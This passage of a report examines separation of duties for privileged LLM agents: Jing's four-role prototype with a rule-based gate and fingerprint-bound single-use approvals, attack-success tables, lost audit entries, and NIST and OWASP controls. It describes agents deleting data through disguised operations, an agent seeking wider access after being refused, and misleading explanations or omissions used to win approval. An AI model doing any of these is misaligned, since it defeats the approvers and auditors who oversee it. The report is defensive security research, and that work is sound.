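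Control of the data may matter even more. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of transcripts, and the company noticed only because it was preparing material for an outsider. An auditor who receives a selection of transcripts cannot tell what is missing, so auditors need a complete list of test runs and the right to choose which ones to read. A yearly audit is also too slow to check every release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. Auditors will therefore also need to examine the process behind each decision.

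## Separating planning, approval, execution and audit in a prototype and in standards

Software can keep the requester, the approver and the record of a single agent action separate before the action happens, whereas an outside auditor can examine a laboratory's decision only after the laboratory has made it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, which the independent researcher Qishuai Jing published in September 2026, tests a prototype with four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate decides on it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor later reads the record. The design follows imperial China, where three government departments drafted, reviewed and executed decisions.

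The gate is an ordinary program with 17 rules, so an agent cannot persuade it as it might persuade a person or another model. Jing assumes that the agent is the attacker or that someone has hijacked it through prompt injection. The gate, its rules and the record are stored where the agent cannot write.

### One deletion through the four roles

Suppose the agent in the opening example wants to delete an old export of customer records to free up space. The planner submits a typed request, which is a form with fixed fields. One field holds the operation, chosen from a short list, and another holds the file's full path. The gate only has to look up these two fields, whereas a gate that reads shell commands has to recognise every form the deletion could take. (The prototype accepts shell commands too.)

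The gate checks the request against its rules and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. If nobody answers within a fixed time, the gate denies the request. Suppose the gate refers the request to the manager, who approves it.

The manager's approval applies to one particular script, which will perform the deletion. The gate stores a fingerprint of that script with the approval. Write H(b) for the fingerprint of a script with bytes b, h for the stored fingerprint, n for the approval's number and U for the set of approvals already used. The executor runs a script b′ only if

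H(b′) = h and n ∉ U

If anyone changes a single character of the script after the manager's decision, the fingerprints differ and the executor refuses to run it. After running the script, the executor adds n to U, so the agent cannot reuse the approval next month, when a newer export may have the same name.

The prototype records the decision, the execution, a receipt and a final entry that closes the case. The auditor reads these entries on a schedule and reports any case that is still open.

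Jing's first version had neither safeguard in full. It checked the fingerprint of the request but not of the script, and in a live test two of seven altered scripts deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none did. Making approvals single-use raised the share of reuse attempts that were blocked from 77.8% to 100%. Testing uncovered these two faults and two others, all of which design review had missed. One of the others was a programming error that made the gate always refuse certain typed requests. In the overall statistics the refusals looked like strictness, so nobody had a reason to investigate them, as with JPMorgan's spreadsheet error.

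The fingerprint covers the script but not the file it deletes. If a colleague saves new records in the export after the manager approves, the same script deletes those as well. The company can also lose its data with all four roles working as designed if the manager approved because the agent described the export as a spare copy when it was the only one.

### The 313 test cases

Jing tested eight variants of the system on 313 cases. These included 54 harmless tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised dangerous operations and 31 cases of tampering with a script or an approval after the decision. In the remaining 32, Jing deliberately broke part of the system, for instance by removing the rules, to see whether it would refuse to act. It refused in 87.5% of these.

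Five of the disguised attacks could not have run on any system, so the success rates below are shares of the other 117.

| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that reads shell commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role design | 30.8% | 0% |
| Same, with a check of the script's exact bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| Same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

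The other three variants are harder to compare. For example, one accepted only typed requests, so it faced only 18 of these attacks, and four succeeded.

The byte check addresses tampering after approval, where it raised the share of blocked attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%. It therefore made no difference to disguised attacks.

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found in Codex and OpenCode, where checks on the form of a request missed deletions that a sandbox prevented. But only the last variant had a sandbox, so the comparison does not measure how much it would have stopped without the four roles. A company that already has a good sandbox may gain much less from the rest of the design than the fall from 98.3% suggests.

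The sandbox also caused all the refusals of harmless work (six of 54 tasks). The gate had treated more of the disk as permitted than the sandbox did, so it passed tasks that the sandbox then blocked. Matching the two areas might remove some of these refusals. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 5% to 22%. Even 5% could annoy users, and some Codex users had already turned off their sandbox to avoid interruptions.

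The final variant did worse on openly dangerous operations. On a separate measure, it wrongly allowed 23.0% of operations, which matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous cases. This may be partly because Jing's main results count every request the gate referred to a person as approved, as if the agent had approved it itself. That assumption is pessimistic, though perhaps not by much, since Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

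### Models told to ask first

A much simpler arrangement is to instruct the agent to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and had each model decide on 150 of the cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 usable decisions) and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

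The same counting rule applies here, and it is harsher on these models than on the gate, because Jing counted an operation as permitted even when the model asked for approval as instructed. GPT-6 Astra is recorded as permitting every dangerous operation, yet it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its decisions across all the cases. The 78.1% therefore estimates what would happen if an agent asked, got no real answer and went ahead, not how often the models ignored the instruction. A careful person answering their questions would have stopped some of these operations.

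Their inconsistency is a more convincing argument against relying on the instruction. Jing used the settings that should make a model's answers most repeatable, and all five answers still agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. Suppose a model refuses a certain request four times out of five, and its answers are independent. An agent that asks three times will get at least one approval with probability

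1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

The gate gives the same answer to the same request as long as its rules stay the same. It has no model costs, while the three models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. Other designs suggest that separation need not slow an agent down much. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) divides an agent into a part that staff can freely reword and a part that acts under approval and audit, and the connection between them took less than 0.2% of total running time.

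### Audit records lost without tampering

The prototype kept a complete record when it handled one case at a time, but when several programs wrote to the record at once, some entries overwrote or garbled others.

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Each action should leave four entries. If each entry had an independent 9.66% chance of being lost, all four would survive for about two thirds of actions (0.9034⁴ ≈ 0.67). With eight programs, the share would fall to about 22%. Real losses probably cluster, which would leave more actions with a full record and more with none.

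An auditor could easily have overlooked the problem, because the software that read the record skipped damaged lines without reporting them. Jing added a lock that lets only one program write at a time, which eliminated the losses in every test but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Jing also recommends a separate check that counts damaged lines.

At Ubiquiti, Sharp had to change the logging settings to get rid of evidence. Here, a company with eight busy agents could have lost almost a third of its log entries without any interference, and signing the entries would not have recovered the missing ones.

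### A simulated sandbox and an absent approver

The 7.7% figure comes partly from simulation, because Jing predicted how the sandbox would respond instead of running every attack in it. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised attacks on a copy of the system. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect.

The two percentages are close mostly by luck. The simulation had predicted that 3.0% of those 66 attacks would succeed, but it had not predicted any of the five that did. Three of the five only deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, while one was a genuine escape. The evidence that the sandbox matters is much stronger. Jing ran 88 attacks with the sandbox on and again with it off. Turning it off let 45 more take effect, and no attack succeeded only with it on.

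Jing also wrote the gate, the attacks and the scoring, and ran everything on one Windows computer. Any attack Jing didn't think of would be missing from both the rules and the tests. However, the paper discloses many unflattering details, including that two test attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file.

The threat model excludes collusion between agents. This omission matters little while a fixed program makes the decisions, because the program has no goals to share with the requester. But Jing suggests later adding a language model to judge questions that depend on context, which would bring back shared blind spots and possible cooperation between model instances.

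The tests had no human approver either. In one unattended run, the agent was refused and asked for wider access on its own initiative. The request failed only because nobody was there to grant it. If a user had been present, they would have made the decision, and Jing warns that "humans are persuadable". The agent would probably have supplied the reason for its request.

### What NIST and OWASP require

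NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of safeguards for US federal agencies and anyone else who adopts it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, covers agents in a chapter of its *AI Security Verification Standard*, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines work NIST has begun on how organisations should identify agents and authorize what they do.

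| Provision | Does it govern who acts or approves? | Does it govern who writes the approver's evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, separation of duties | Yes | Only in keeping control of access apart from control of audit |
| AC-6, least privilege | Yes, by limiting what each party can do | Not directly |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | Only for changes to logs | It protects logs, but does not require approvers to use them |
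| OWASP's rule on access decisions | Yes, a model may not decide | Partly, since a model's assertion cannot override the check |
| Booth and colleagues' paper | It asks questions but sets no rule | No |

NIST's AC-5 control requires an organisation to list the duties that need separating and set people's access to match. NIST describes these as duties of different "individuals or roles", so a company could assign the roles of requester and reviewer to two copies of one model and argue that it complied. A related control requires two authorized people to approve certain actions. NIST suggests rotating them to make collusion harder, but rotation does little when the approvers are copies of one model.

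AC-6 expressly covers programs that act on a user's behalf, which includes agents. AC-6 can also protect evidence as a side effect. If the agent in the opening example does not need to edit test logs, least privilege means it should not be able to, and a manager can then rely on those logs. But a company could apply AC-6 carefully to the customer database and never consider the files used to produce the agent's reliability summary.

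AU-9 comes closer because it protects a log's settings as well as its entries, so it would cover the kind of change Sharp made. But the basic control guards against unauthorized changes, so it does little to stop an administrator who is authorized to make them. NIST therefore offers stronger versions, such as keeping logs on a separate machine, requiring two people to delete them, and denying privileged users control of logs that record their own activity. Another control, AU-5, requires an alert when logging fails, which would have helped with Jing's lost entries if the software had detected the loss.

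The catalogue also contains a control similar to Jing's byte check. Under AU-10, an organisation can record who produced a piece of information and who reviewed it, and use a fingerprint to check that nobody changed it in between. For the manager's summary, this would at least establish that the agent wrote it.

NIST's clearest rule about who writes evidence appears under CA-2, which covers assessments of security controls. A senior official must authorize a federal agency's system before it goes into operation. One CA-2 provision calls for independent assessors, who may not assess their own work or have a conflict of interest. If an organisation is too small for that, independent experts can review the results instead. The manager in the opening example lacked this independent check. But the provision covers assessments of a system's safeguards, not the new permission requests that a running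 agent may make several times a day.

### OWASP's approval rules

OWASP requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to enforce every access decision. A model's statement that a user is allowed to do something must not override the check. The rule is numbered 9.6.4 in a spring 2026 copy of the chapter, and Jing cites it as C9.5.3 in version 1.0, the stable release.

The spring text also requires privileged or irreversible actions, such as merging code or deleting data, to wait for explicit approval from a person. Read literally, this means a model reviewer like Codex's Auto-review could not approve them alone. Each approval must be tied to the exact action and the requester's identity, work only once and expire after a set time. Expiry would partly address the problem of the export that changes after the manager approves its deletion, because it leaves less time for such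 a change.

The approver must also see the complete details of the action, not shortened or reworded. This requirement does govern evidence, because it prevents the agent's summary from replacing the action itself. It would have helped Alice, the user in Conseca's example, whose rule allowed more recipients than its explanation suggested. But when a code change is very long, the reviewer may still rely on the description.

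An approver can see every detail of an action and still not know whether it is right. In the example of the 38 duplicate customer records, the approver would see all 38 record numbers and the exact command, but would still be relying on the agent's claim that the records were duplicates. OWASP's approval rules don't require the approver to check the records, whereas Clark and Wilson's warehouse clerk counts the boxes. OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agents does include fake explanations that lead people to approve unsafe actions, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*.

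### NIST's work on agent identity

Booth and colleagues published their draft in February 2026 to gather comments for a possible demonstration project. They ask how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, how to tie its identity to the person who approves its actions, and how the agent might convey its intent. The project's initial scope excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

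They also ask how to make agents' records of their actions and intentions verifiable and safe from tampering. Such protection does not solve the problem Zhao identified, that an agent can leave things out of a log it writes itself, and an agent's stated intentions are even harder to verify than its actions.

Another of their proposals, more promising for approvers, is to track where an agent's prompts and data came from and use this when deciding what the agent may do. The same tracking could show which parts of a permission request rest on the agent's own statements and which rest on records the agent cannot change. A manager could then refuse permanent write access when all the supporting evidence came from the agent, and accept weaker evidence for an action that is easy to undo.

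NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session. The notice describes the demonstration as still planned.
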